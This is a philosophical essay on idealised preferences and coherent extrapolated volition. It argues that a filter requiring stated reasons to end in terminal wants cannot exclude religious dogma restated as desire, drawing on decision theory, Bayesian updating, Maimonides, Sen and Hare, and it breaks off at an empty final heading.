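# Restating Dogma as Desire: Can a Test of Reasons Keep Doctrine out of Idealised Preferences?

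## Idealised preferences and the rule that asks for reasons

An idealised preference is what a person would want after certain improvements, usually more knowledge and better reasoning. Philosophers use the notion to explain what is good for people, or what they ought to value, in terms of their own minds rather than an outside standard. Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), uses "idealizing subjectivism" for the general view that what people should value depends on what idealised versions of them would value. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, lists among the view's academic ancestors the reflective equilibrium of John Rawls and Nelson Goodman, in which a person adjusts principles and particular judgements until they fit together, and the ideal-advisor theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton.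 The notion also has a practical use, because anyone who acts for other people has to choose between what those people ask for and what they would ask for if they understood their situation better. A designer who wants a powerful AI to act for everybody faces that choice on the largest scale.

People want many things on the authority of a scripture, a party or a founder. Such a commitment is dogmatic if its holder has closed it to revision by evidence or argument. To keep dogmatic commitments out of the idealised set, a rule could count a preference only if its holder can support it by consistent reasoning that ends in something he wants for its own sake. "The authority says so" would not be enough. But a believer can satisfy this rule by presenting the doctrine itself as something he wants for its own sake. How serious that problem is depends on the rule's purpose, and therefore on why anyone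 would look past stated preferences in the first place.

### From stated wishes to idealised ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay about what a superintelligent AI should aim at, starts with a man called Fred and two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the person he asks knows it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would grant his request without helping him. Yudkowsky offers several accounts of what has gone wrong: Fred will be disappointed, he will look back and wish he had chosen differently, and he would have chosen box B had he known one plain fact. The most useful account here is that Fred wanted the box with the diamond in it, and asked for box A only because he guessed wrong.

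People's current wishes are probably "confused, biased, ignorant, inconsistent, and self-destructive", as *Positive Alignment* (2026) sums up Yudkowsky's argument, and a machine powerful enough to grant them would do harm by granting them literally. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that AI systems in daily conversation with people help to form the preferences they serve. A standard of satisfying expressed preferences therefore cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that gets them to comply by shaping what they want.

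There are also reasons to be wary, some of which Yudkowsky gives. He thinks that, among ordinary humans, nobody should extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at it and too fond of meddling in other lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, he adds, the friend should accept Fred's answer. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) raises a deeper objection. It disputes the assumption that a hypothetical state of long reflection, with all inconsistencies resolved, reflects human values more truly than the messy preferences people express now. That objection is strong against remote idealisations, but it has very little force against correcting Fred's guess about the box, and most theories of idealised preference get their appeal from cases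 like Fred's.

Yudkowsky proposes that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want under four conditions, wherever people's wishes would agree. He calls this coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

- "Knew more" covers the boxes: Fred with the right information asks for box B.
- "Thought faster" covers conclusions that people would reach with more time. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, see a much simpler way. Yudkowsky stretches the phrase to include thinking better as well as faster.
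- "Were more the people we wished we were" covers wants that their owners would disown. Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. An inspection of Fred's mind shows that he simply hates Steve and that the explanation is rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and with less hatred he would be horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.
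- "Had grown up farther together" covers the effect that people have on one another. The extrapolation should model them in company, arguing and learning, and not as each would turn out alone in a padded cell.

The word "coherent" is easy to misread. It does not mean that each person's wants are free of contradiction. Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, with no strong disagreement against them. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, gives the example that nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, while people might never agree on pizza toppings; the AI should prevent the first and leave the second alone. Nor is coherence a majority vote. A weak and confused preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent, and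 it takes less agreement to block an outcome than to bring one about. (Further on in the same essay Yudkowsky demotes these weighting rules to something the AI's starting design might or might not include.)

Yudkowsky uses a different word, "muddle", for self-contradiction within one person. His example is somebody who would not want a banana if he got one, but would complain if he didn't get one. Muddle makes a wish count for less, but it does not disqualify the person. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, and lists refusing to deal with that person among the unhelpful responses. Better responses include offering all three toppings at once and seeing which one the person picks.

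CEV has no list of approved ends. If people would still want something after all the improvements, and their wishes agree, the AI is to pursue it, whatever it is. *Position* (2026) calls CEV "volitional all the way down" and would add some fixed constraints, such as honesty, that no one's wishes could override.

### Where a chain of reasons stops

David Hume gave the standard everyday example in the eighteenth century. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, he writes that a man asked why he exercises will answer that he wants to keep his health. Asked why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he can offer no further reason. In this example, exercise and health are instrumental wants, meaning that he wants them because he believes they lead to something else. Freedom from pain is a terminal want, which he has for its own sake. The same thing can be an instrumental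 want for one person and a terminal want for another. Hume's man might also want health because his work requires it, work because it brings money, and money because it buys pleasure, which he again has no further reason for wanting.

Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) puts the distinction into the notation of decision theory. Let *U* give the worth of each outcome to a person and *P* the probability of each outcome given an action. The expected utility of an action *a* is then

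EU(*a*) = Σ *U*(*o*) × *P*(*o* | *a*), summed over all outcomes *o*.

Someone whose sister has pneumonia wants her to live, so *U* assigns 1 to her survival and 0 to her death. They believe she will survive with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't, so giving the drug scores 0.9 and withholding it scores 0.3. *U* contains only terminal wants, such as the want that she live, so the want to give her penicillin isn't in it and comes from the probabilities instead. If the person believed that penicillin makes pneumonia worse, with the two probabilities swapped, they would want to keep the drug from her but would still want her to live. In this simple model, a change in factual belief can reverse an instrumental want but does not change a terminal one. Yudkowsky warns that real minds don't separate the two so clearly. "We should ban guns" and "we should save lives" feel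 like the same sort of conviction, and people often cannot tell which of their wants derive from others.

If the questions never ran out, the chain of reasons would either go on forever or return to an earlier link, as when a person wants money for the sake of health and health for the sake of money. In both cases they would want each thing only for the sake of another, and nothing would explain why they care about any of it. Hume thought an endless series impossible: "Something must be desirable on its own account". Aristotle had said in *Nicomachean Ethics* that if people chose everything for the sake of something else, desire would be "empty and vain". He was looking for a single end behind all human action, but the argument requires only that each chain end somewhere, and different chains can end in different places. The philosopher William Frankena's list of things good in themselves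 includes life, health, pleasure and some two dozen other items, and Arbital remarks that even this list is surely incomplete.

Frankena's list is a list of goods, though, and a person can want something worthless for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* explains intrinsic value as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake". A rule that traces reasons back to a terminal want settles only whether somebody wants a thing for its own sake, not whether it has intrinsic value.

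### The justification filter

The rule can now take the form of a short procedure. Someone states a preference, and whoever is deciding what counts does the following.

1. List the reasons that the person offers for it.
2. Check the reasons for contradiction. The beliefs must be compatible with one another, and the preferences must not conflict, as they do when someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.
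3. Trace each reason to its end by asking "why?" until the person has no further answer.
4. Accept the preference if at least one chain ends in a terminal want. Reject it if every chain ends in an authority's word or goes round in a circle.

The second step resembles an existing proposal for eliciting preferences. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) proposes building in transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. After each answer, the method fills in the preferences that follow from those already given, and it skips any question whose answer could create a circle. It argues that this is needed because people often choose in circles even though they fully accept transitivity as a principle. A filter that excluded everyone who slipped would therefore exclude a great many people, so a sensible version would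 let them notice the conflict and repair it.

A believer might support closing all shops on a holy day because scripture commands it. This is his only reason, and it contradicts nothing else he believes. Asked why the command matters, he says that it is scripture and gives no further reason. The filter rejects his preference. His neighbour, who does not share his religion, also wants the shops closed, so that shop workers can have a day at home with their children. Her chain of reasons ends in concern for those families, and her preference counts. They favour the same law but get different results because the filter judges each person's reasons for supporting the law, not the law itself.

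The best case for letting a chain of reasons end at a want but not at an authority seems to me to be that a command, by itself, gives no motive to someone who does not care about it. "Scripture commands it" is a statement about a text, so a believer who stops there still has to explain why she should do what it says. Someone who stops at "I hate pain" has nothing left to explain. This does not make all reliance on authority dogmatic. When a patient takes a pill because her doctor told her to, the doctor's word supports her belief that the pill will make her better, and her chain continues to her health and the pain she wants to be rid of. This is a decent case for the filter, but when the believer supplies the missing link in her own chain, it may well be a want too.

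The filter is a schematic rule for examining, on its own, one idea from theories of idealised preference, that a desire should need reasons to support it. CEV as Yudkowsky published it contains no such test. Its nearest equivalents are that it gives less weight to muddled wishes and that it includes in a person's volition only the desires the person would want included. In the story of Fred and Steve, the AI looks into Fred's mind and ignores his explanation, whereas the filter uses only the explanation a person gives. CEV also has no special treatment for scripture. Yudkowsky thinks that people who knew more and thought better would come to see a holy book as the source of all goodness only if it really were. How much religious commitment more knowledge would in fact remove is a separate question.

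### Five wants that a good filter keeps

A rule can exclude dogma by excluding nearly everything, so any version of the filter needs testing against wants that nobody would call dogmatic. Five are enough for this test: love of one's child, keeping a promise to a dead friend, devotion to music, loyalty to a family custom, and hatred of cruelty.

All five are ordinary terminal wants, and the people who have them quickly run out of reasons. A mother wants her son to do well. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* considers a philosopher who insists that she really wants her own happiness and helps her son as a means to it. Yudkowsky answers with a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck. She expected no happiness from that. She wanted her son to live, and had no further end in wanting it. Someone who keeps a promise to a dead friend cannot say that the friend will be pleased.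 A cellist can describe what she hears in a Bach suite, but if a listener asks why that should matter, she has no further reason to give and can only play it again. Reasons for hating cruelty run out at about the point where Hume's questions about pain ended.

A filter that removed these wants would have defeated the purpose of idealisation. The point of looking past Fred's request was to get him the diamond he wanted, and things like these five are what most people ultimately want. Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint about plans to give an AI a short list of moral commandments. He argues that human psychology has hundreds of drives, and that even if ten commandments captured ten of them well, the AI would disregard the rest and might keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. A filter that demanded a further reason for every want would do even worse. Every chain of reasons ends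 in something for which the person has no further reason, so the filter would remove every preference.

So the filter has to accept "I just want it" as an answer, and loyalty to a family custom shows why this is awkward. A woman asked why her family eats carp on Christmas Eve may answer that her grandmother always insisted on it. That answer relies on someone else's word, so if the questions stop there, the filter rejects her along with the believer. She will probably add that she wants the custom to continue for its own sake, which passes, but the believer can say the same about the holy day.

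## How a command is restated as a want

The believer who wanted the shops closed on the holy day failed the test because his reasons ended at "scripture commands it". Suppose he is interviewed again, having learned nothing new, and would still vote for the same law. This time, when the interviewer asks why the command matters, his answer begins with "I want", and when she asks why he wants that, he says he just does. His reasons now end in a terminal want, so his preference counts.

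Someone who restates a command as a want need not be dishonest. Believers described obedience as desire long before anyone thought of filtering preferences. The speaker of Psalm 40 tells God, "To do Your will, my God, have I desired". *Midrash Tanchuma, Shmini 8*, a rabbinic commentary in Sefaria's online library of Jewish texts, quotes the verse to introduce the rules about which animals Jews may eat.

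### Four ways to finish the sentence

The believer could finish his "I want" in at least four ways.

- "I want the shops closed on this day." This is a content want, a terminal want for the particular thing that scripture commands, and it makes no mention of scripture.
- "I want to do whatever scripture commands." This is an obedience want. Closing the shops is now only an instrumental want, which he has because he believes that scripture commands it.
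- "I want to be a faithful person." This is a want about his own character, and keeping the holy day is part of what he thinks such a person does.
- "I love God, and this is how I show it." His reasons end in love for someone else, much as a mother's end in her son.

All four pass the filter and lead to the same vote unless the command changes. Suppose scholars he trusts discover that a copyist garbled the verse. The original might order shops to stay open so that travellers can eat, or it might have nothing to do with shops.

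| What he wants for its own sake | If scripture commands opening | If scripture has no rule about shops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shops closed on this day | Still wants them closed | Still wants them closed |
| To do whatever scripture commands | Wants them open | Has no preference |
| To be a faithful person | Depends on what he thinks faithfulness is | Depends on what he thinks faithfulness is |
| To show his love for God | Wants them open, if he thinks God wants that | May keep the day anyway, as a gift |

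The obedience want works like the wish to give penicillin to a sick sister. Let *U* be 1 if he does what scripture commands and 0 if he doesn't. At first he thinks there is a 0.9 probability that scripture commands closing the shops and a 0.1 probability that it commands opening them, so the expected value of *U* is 0.9 for closing and 0.1 for opening. The scholars' discovery swaps the probabilities, and his preference reverses although *U* has not changed. If he has only the content want, *U* is 1 when the shops are closed, whatever the verse turns out to mean, so he may end up campaigning against what his scripture commands.

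The want to be faithful is harder to predict. Patriarch Nikon's reforms of Russian church ritual in the 1650s included a change to the number of fingers worshippers used to make the sign of the cross. Both the people who followed the new rule and the Old Believers, who were persecuted for keeping the old one, thought they were being faithful. A man who loves God as just and merciful has a reason to doubt a report that God has commanded something vicious, but he would have no such reason if he only wanted to obey.

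Most believers probably have some mixture of the four. As long as the command stays the same, a believer may be unable to tell which of them moves him.

### A utility function for any doctrine

The filter's check for contradiction cannot stop a doctrine from passing as a want just because it is strange or rigid. This follows from an elementary result in the theory of choice. If a person can compare any two of a finite set of outcomes, and the comparisons never go round in a circle, then each outcome can be given a number so that the preferred outcome in any pair has the higher number. This assignment is called a utility function.

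Writing one for a doctrine takes a line. Let *K* be the set of outcomes that comply with the doctrine. Then

*u*(*x*) = 1 if *x* is in *K*, and *u*(*x*) = 0 otherwise.

A ranking by these numbers cannot contain a circle, since some number would then have to be greater than itself. The construction works whatever the doctrine is about: *K* could contain the worlds where shops close on the holy day or the worlds where everyone wears green on Tuesdays. (If a doctrine contradicts itself so badly that no outcome complies, *K* is empty and everything scores 0. The believer then has to decide which half of the doctrine to follow.)

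Suppose the shops can stay closed all day (A), open in the afternoon (B) or open all day (C). If scripture commands a full day's closure, *u*(A) = 1 and *u*(B) = *u*(C) = 0. The believer prefers A to both B and C, and is indifferent between B and C. These preferences are consistent. So are those of a believer who thinks half a day's observance is better than none, but they need different numbers, such as 2, 1 and 0.

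Lecture slides from Columbia University give an example with the same pattern. Croft picks Jaffa Cakes whenever they are on offer, and a Kit Kat over Lays crisps. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit these choices. So do 100,000, −1 and −2, or 1, 0.9999 and 0.998, because only the order matters. If A, B and C replace the snacks, all of these functions also fit the believer who prefers half a day to nothing, and his neighbour, who prefers a free morning to none for the sake of the shop workers' families. The same utility function can therefore represent a liking for cake, a religious duty or concern for other people's families. Choices between gambles would determine the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers, but they would still not reveal anyone's reasons.

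Part of the trouble is that the word "preference" can mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* defines it as a comparison of options by how desirable or choice-worthy they are, but leaves open what making that comparison consists of. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call preference a "thin" concept because it can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or a considered judgement in its favour. The economist Amartya Sen had objected in *Rational Fools* (1977) that economists give each person one preference ordering and expect it to represent that person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done and actual choices. Sen wrote that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool", in a passage quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006).

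Suppose the believer is a grocer. His shop would take in the most money under C, and he would most enjoy B, because he finds a whole day of observance dull. He votes for A because he thinks it is right. The compliance function fits his vote, but that is no evidence that he wants A for its own sake. In the penicillin example, *U* contained only terminal wants because Yudkowsky set it up that way, whereas numbers fitted to a person's choices may also reflect other things. The function does establish that nobody can show the grocer to be inconsistent if he says compliance is what he ultimately wants.

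Writers on AI have argued over the same result, because some of them hoped to infer from consistency alone that an advanced AI would pursue goals. Grace (2021), in an essay for the research group AI Impacts, sets out an objection using the example of a creature twitching on the ground. The creature counts as a perfect maximiser if its utility function returns 1 for whatever it does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A liking for apples could explain the purchases, but so could a function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to every other. The compliance function is less contrived than either of these functions because the doctrine exists before the believer acts, so the function can guide him and an observer can use it to predict what he will do.

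This freedom has a limit. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* shows that consistency rules out some behaviour if values attach only to the final state, whereas any behaviour is optimal if rewards along the way can be chosen freely. A filter could allow only wants about final states. That would cause trouble for the want to obey. If an authority orders shops to close one week and open the next, an obedient man prefers "closed" and then "open", and he looks inconsistent unless the description of each outcome includes the order. But keeping a promise to a dead friend has the same structure. If a man plants roses on her grave because of a promise he made her years ago, a description of the grave as it is now leaves out the promise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the reward functions common in AI, which add up a score for each moment, cannot easily express the desire to keep a promise. Restricting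 the filter to final states would therefore exclude a want that a good filter keeps.

### Three people with the same answer

Three people might tell the interviewer, in identical words, that they want the holy day kept for its own sake.

One speaker is lying. He keeps the day because the authority says so, and would admit this to a friend, but he has learned which answer passes the test. Another deceives himself, like Fred, who rationalised his hatred of Steve. He believes what he says, but he acts out of fear of the congregation, and if the command lapsed he would be surprised at his own relief. The third is a sincere convert, in that he first kept the day because somebody told him to and now has the want he reports.

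Torah In Motion's *Shemini*, a commentary on a weekly Bible reading, describes something close to this in the first person. The writer, who learned before being able to speak that one does not eat meat with milk, has no desire for non-kosher food and considers this a natural result of that upbringing. Having no appetite for cheeseburgers is not quite the same as wanting, for its own sake, to keep the rule against them, but the account makes it easy to believe that a command can change what a person wants without any deceit on that person's part.

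The filter tests only stated reasons, so the liar, the self-deceived man and the convert get the same result if they give the same reasons. Longer questioning would catch some liars, since a careless one will eventually contradict himself. But it would also catch honest people who express themselves badly, and it would miss a liar with a good memory.

A procedure that could inspect minds, as Yudkowsky imagines for CEV, would be better at catching the liar and the self-deceived man, because what they say about themselves is false. But it would find nothing false in the convert's statement, so even perfect lie detection would not settle whether a sincere want that began as a command should count.

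### Love of music and love of obedience

The convert can defend himself by pointing to the cellist, whose devotion to music the filter is supposed to keep. His argument has four premises.

1. The filter requires nothing of a terminal want except consistency with the person's other beliefs and wants.
2. A person can consistently love music for its own sake.
3. A person can consistently love obedience for its own sake.
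4. If two wants both meet every requirement of a rule, the rule must treat them alike.

The filter must therefore admit both wants or neither. If it admits neither, it rejects wants that meet its only requirement, including the mother's love for her son and the cellist's love of music, so it has to admit the want to obey.

The first premise describes the filter accurately by design, and expected utility theory shares the feature it describes. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues put it, the theory covers instrumental rationality and not value rationality. It shows people how to satisfy their preferences and constrains how those preferences fit together, but it doesn't explain where preferences should come from. Nobody is likely to dispute the premise about music.

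Love of obedience can be consistent even when commands conflict, just as love of music can be consistent when two concerts fall on the same evening. Scripture may require a pharmacist to keep the holy day and also to save a life. The pharmacist then needs a rule about which command comes first, and most religious traditions that have lasted supply one. A better objection than conflicting commands is that perhaps nobody wants obedience for its own sake, and people obey because they fear punishment or think that the authority knows best. If so, the chain of reasons continues to a desire for safety or for doing what is right, and the believer's preference passes the consistency check on that basis instead. His preference would then depend on a belief about the authority, which more knowledge might overturn but a consistency check would not.

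The two wants do differ. Unlike the cellist, the obedient man lets somebody else decide what he will want next. A law that closes every shop also imposes on people who do not share his religion, while playing a cello suite affects the neighbours at most. But a filter that used either difference would add a requirement, and the first premise would be false of it. The argument shows only that this filter cannot separate the obedient man's want from the cellist's. It leaves open whether the two wants deserve equal respect. A check for consistency excludes very little anyway, as philosophers' examples of consistent but repellent people show.

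### Whether sincere obedience should count

If the interviewer could pick out the sincere converts, there would be a good case for counting what they want. Most people alive belong to a religion, and many of them organise their lives around obedience to God. A nun who has taken a vow of obedience may have thought harder about it than most people think about their careers. Counting the cellist's devotion but discarding the nun's would rank ways of life by the taste of whoever designed the filter, which idealisation was supposed to avoid. It is also not odd in itself to let another person's word settle what one does. Someone keeping a promise to a dead friend does this, as does a father who paints his daughter's room green because she asked for green.

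The dead friend can't ask for anything more, though, and the father would refuse if his daughter asked him to burn the house down. An unlimited want to obey, by contrast, covers orders that nobody has yet given and that the obedient person has never considered. It also gives the authority extra weight in any count. Suppose that in a town of 3,000 people, 900 want the shops closed for reasons of their own, 1,100 want them open, and 1,000 want only to do what their leader commands. If the leader orders closure, closure wins by 1,900 to 1,100. If he changes his mind overnight, opening wins by 2,100 to 900. The leader therefore decides the result, even though the town counts all 3,000 people's wants.

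The case for counting is therefore much stronger for some of the four forms than for others, yet the filter admits them all on the same terms. A person who sincerely wants a quiet holy day, or who keeps it out of love for God, has a want of his own that pluralists have good reason to respect. The same goes for a want to be faithful, if he has some idea of faithfulness beyond doing as he is told. A want to do whatever an authority commands is more doubtful, even when it is sincere.

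### "I do indeed want to, yet I must not"

Many believers would refuse to restate their commitments as wants, because they think a commandment is a different kind of thing. In *Commentary on the Mishnah*, the medieval philosopher and legal scholar Maimonides discusses an apparent disagreement on this point between philosophers and the rabbis. The philosophers held that a man who does right because he desires to is better than one who has to fight his desires. The rabbis seemed to hold the reverse. In one saying, they tell a man not to claim that he does not want to eat meat with milk or to wear wool mixed with linen. He should say "I do indeed want to, yet I must not", because his Father in heaven has forbidden it.

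Maimonides reconciles the two views by dividing the laws into two kinds. Everyone agrees that killing, theft and fraud are evil, and a person with no desire for them is better than one who has to resist the desire. Ritual prohibitions are different, because "were it not for the Law" the acts they forbid would not be transgressions. A man should keep his natural inclination toward these acts and abstain only because of the law. Maimonides observes that the rabbis' examples are all ritual ones, and none of them has a man say that he would like to kill but may not.

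Someone who follows this teaching will do badly in the interview. His objection to murder passes the filter because it ends in a hatred of cruelty, but his refusal to eat a cheeseburger fails because it ends in "my Father has forbidden it". Worse, he has admitted that he would like a cheeseburger, and that want passes because it ends in the pleasure of eating one. The filter counts his appetite and rejects his restraint, which is the opposite of how he has chosen to live. His brother keeps the same diet but is willing to say "I want to keep the law for its own sake", so the brother's restraint counts.

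Sen's work explains why a single ranking of wants serves the candid brother so badly. *Rational Fools* contrasts sympathy with commitment. Someone acts from sympathy if he helps because another person's suffering makes him miserable. He acts from commitment if the suffering leaves his own welfare untouched but he thinks it wrong and is ready to do something about it. *Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking*, which traces how Sen developed the idea, says that commitment casts doubt on describing economic behaviour as the maximisation of a person's utility. Sen's remedy was a richer structure that includes rankings of rankings. The candid brother could then report that his appetite ranks the cheeseburger first but that he would rather live by a ranking that puts it last. The filter can record the second fact only if he calls it a want.

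A defender of the filter may reply that the candid brother obviously does want to obey, and wants it more than the cheeseburger, because he chose to obey. In this broad sense, people want whatever they choose to do. *Rational Fools* calls the corresponding assumption in economics "definitional egoism", because anyone whose choices are consistent counts by definition as maximising his own utility. If "want" has this broad meaning, the man who stopped at "scripture commands it" had a want all along, and the filter wrongly rejected him. If it has the narrower meaning of being drawn to something, the candid brother is right that he has no such want, and the filter rejects him for saying so.

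A kind interviewer might try to help him by asking whether he doesn't, after all, want to do his Father's will. If he says yes, he passes. But she could have asked the same question of the believer at his first interview, and of everyone else whose reasons ended in an authority's word. The filter would then reject only people who understood the hint and still didn't say yes.

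## Dogmatism that contains no contradiction

If the interviewer hints at "I want" until everyone says it, only the filter's check for contradiction is left. That check is not enough, because a dogmatist can be perfectly consistent, and a single-minded one finds this easier than most people do. A strict check might still exclude some dogmatists without anyone having to judge their doctrine, since dogmatic people often have beliefs or wants that conflict.

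### Why one want is never inconsistent alone

Consistency is a relation among attitudes, so a preference for tea over coffee is neither consistent nor inconsistent on its own. The exception is a desire for something impossible, such as wanting the shops to be open and closed at the same moment. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, points out that a set of desires may be irrational even if no desire in it is. His example is a circle of three preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Dropping any one of them removes the circle, and consistency gives no reason to drop one rather than another.

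Whole systems of thought can also be free of contradiction. *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* (2014) describes how Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, found utilitarianism and rational egoism each coherent, but concluded that practical reason was incoherent because the two conflicted and no higher principle settled the matter. That conclusion troubles only someone who is drawn to both. Someone who accepts only egoism has no contradiction to resolve, and neither does a dogmatist who accepts very little besides his own doctrine.

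### The standard conditions on preference

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences over gambles and guaranteed outcomes meet four conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility.

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
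- Independence: if the person prefers A to B, he also prefers a mixture of A and C to a mixture of B and C in the same proportions.
- Continuity: if he prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability *p*, above 0 and below 1, at which a gamble that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise is exactly as good as B.

The usual argument for transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. In the example from AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), someone prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. She will pay a tiny sum each time to swap her apple for a quince, the quince for a pear, and the pear for an apple, which leaves her with the fruit she started with and less money.

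A believer who cares only about whether the shops close on the holy day, and who ranks every gamble by its probability of closure, meets all four conditions. His preferences are complete and transitive because he ranks gambles by a single number. Suppose that gamble L gives a probability of 0.9, M gives 0.6 and N gives 0.1. If he mixes L and M half and half with N, the probabilities become 0.5 and 0.35, so he still prefers the mixture that contains L, as independence requires. Continuity requires a *p* at which 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.6, and the solution is *p* = 0.625.

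A filter built on the four conditions would let the single-minded believer through but flag many of his neighbours. The economist Maurice Allais showed why with a pair of choices he devised in the 1950s. In the first, people can have a million for certain, or a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In the second, they choose between an 11 per cent chance of one million and a 10 per cent chance of five million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of five million in the second. This pattern breaks independence, because the second choice is just the first with an 89 per cent chance of a million removed from both options.

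The conditions do catch some kinds of dogmatist. Suppose the believer is again the grocer, and he would like to be rich, but not at any risk to the holy day. He prefers riches with the shops closed to a modest living with the shops closed, and prefers either to open shops. Continuity requires him to accept some small risk of open shops for a good enough chance of riches. He refuses every such risk, so he fails that condition. But he could easily meet it by giving closure a value of 1,000,000 and riches a value of 1. This would commit him to accepting a risk of just under one in a million, a change that nobody watching him would notice.

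Requiring preferences to be complete rules out those of a believer who won't say whether it is worse to profane the holy day or to let a stranger die, because he thinks such things are not his to weigh. Unfortunately, it also rules out those of a mother who cannot say which of her two children she would save from a fire.

### A belief that evidence cannot move

The filter checks beliefs for contradiction as well, and here too a closed mind can pass. Bayes' rule says how confident a person should be in a hypothesis *H* after learning some evidence *E*:

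P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) P(*H*) / [P(*E* | *H*) P(*H*) + P(*E* | not-*H*) P(not-*H*)].

Let *H* be the claim that a certain book is the word of God. If the believer starts with P(*H*) = 1, then P(not-*H*) = 0 and the second term in the denominator vanishes. What remains is P(*E* | *H*) divided by itself, which is 1. The evidence may be wildly improbable on his view and his confidence will still not move. (If his view makes the evidence strictly impossible, the rule divides by zero and gives no answer.)

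A believer who starts at 0.999 sounds almost as certain. But suppose this believer learns of several independent discoveries, each ten times as likely if the book is not the word of God as if it is. Each one divides the odds in the book's favour by ten.

| Discoveries so far | Starting from 1 | Starting from 0.999 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.909 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.500 |
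| 4 | 1 | 0.091 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.001 |

The believer in the middle column breaks no law of probability. Statisticians who want to exclude him add a further requirement, that nobody should give a probability of 0 or 1 to anything logic leaves open. This is good advice, but it does not follow from consistency. Dennis Lindley named the requirement Cromwell's rule, after the letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

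Cromwell's rule doesn't help much either. A believer can obey it by starting one part in 10³⁰ short of certainty, and then he would need thirty such discoveries to reach even odds. Or he can start at 0.999 and hold that God plants misleading evidence to test the faithful, so that each discovery is just as probable if the book is divine as if it isn't. P(*E* | *H*) then equals P(*E* | not-*H*), and his confidence stays at 0.999 however many discoveries he makes. Better information may still move many actual believers, whose beliefs are less carefully protected against evidence.

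### Hare's fanatic

Philosophers have tried to make consistency more demanding by applying it to moral language. R. M. Hare held that anyone who says a person ought to do something must prescribe the same for every situation with the same properties, whoever is in it. As the profile *Richard Hare* on utilitarianism.net explains, somebody therefore reasons badly if he thinks it wrong for you to break a promise to him but acceptable for him to break the same promise to you in exactly the same situation.

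In one of Hare's cases, A owes money to B, and B owes money to C. B would like to put A in prison for not paying. If B says he ought to, he has to accept that C ought to imprison him too. He isn't willing to accept that, so he must give up the claim that he ought to imprison A.

The argument works because B wants to stay out of prison. Hare also considered a Nazi so committed to his cause that he prescribes the extermination of all Jews, including himself if he turned out to be one. This man applies his principle to everybody, and in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) Hare accepted that argument could not defeat him, but took comfort in how few such people there are. By *Moral Thinking* (1981) he thought argument could defeat the fanatic. To judge the victim's situation properly, the fanatic must imagine being in it with the victim's own preferences. Hare believed that anyone who did this fully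 would acquire a present preference, as strong as the victim's, against being killed in that situation. Everyone who thought clearly would give equal weight to equally strong preferences, and the combined preferences of millions would outweigh the fanatic's ideal.

Chappell (2008), in *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism*, objects that the fanatic can admit that he would want to live if he were a Jew, but deny that he now wants to live in that case. Decent people do much the same. Chappell imagines having racist preferences and finds that he does not want anyone to satisfy them. He hopes that his racist counterpart would meet a greater variety of people and change. Hare knew the difference between the two admissions but thought that vivid enough imagination would lead a person from the first to the second. The racist example is good evidence that it need not.

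A reader of Chappell's essay suggested that the fanatic hasn't universalised, because he gives other people's preferences less weight than his own. Chappell replies that if "universalise" means giving everyone's preferences equal weight, Hare has put his conclusion into the definition. Equal weight may well be the right principle, but a man can reject it without contradicting himself. The believer with his closing law is in an easier position than the Nazi, since he already lives under the rule he wants to impose.

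### Caligula and the man who ignores Tuesdays

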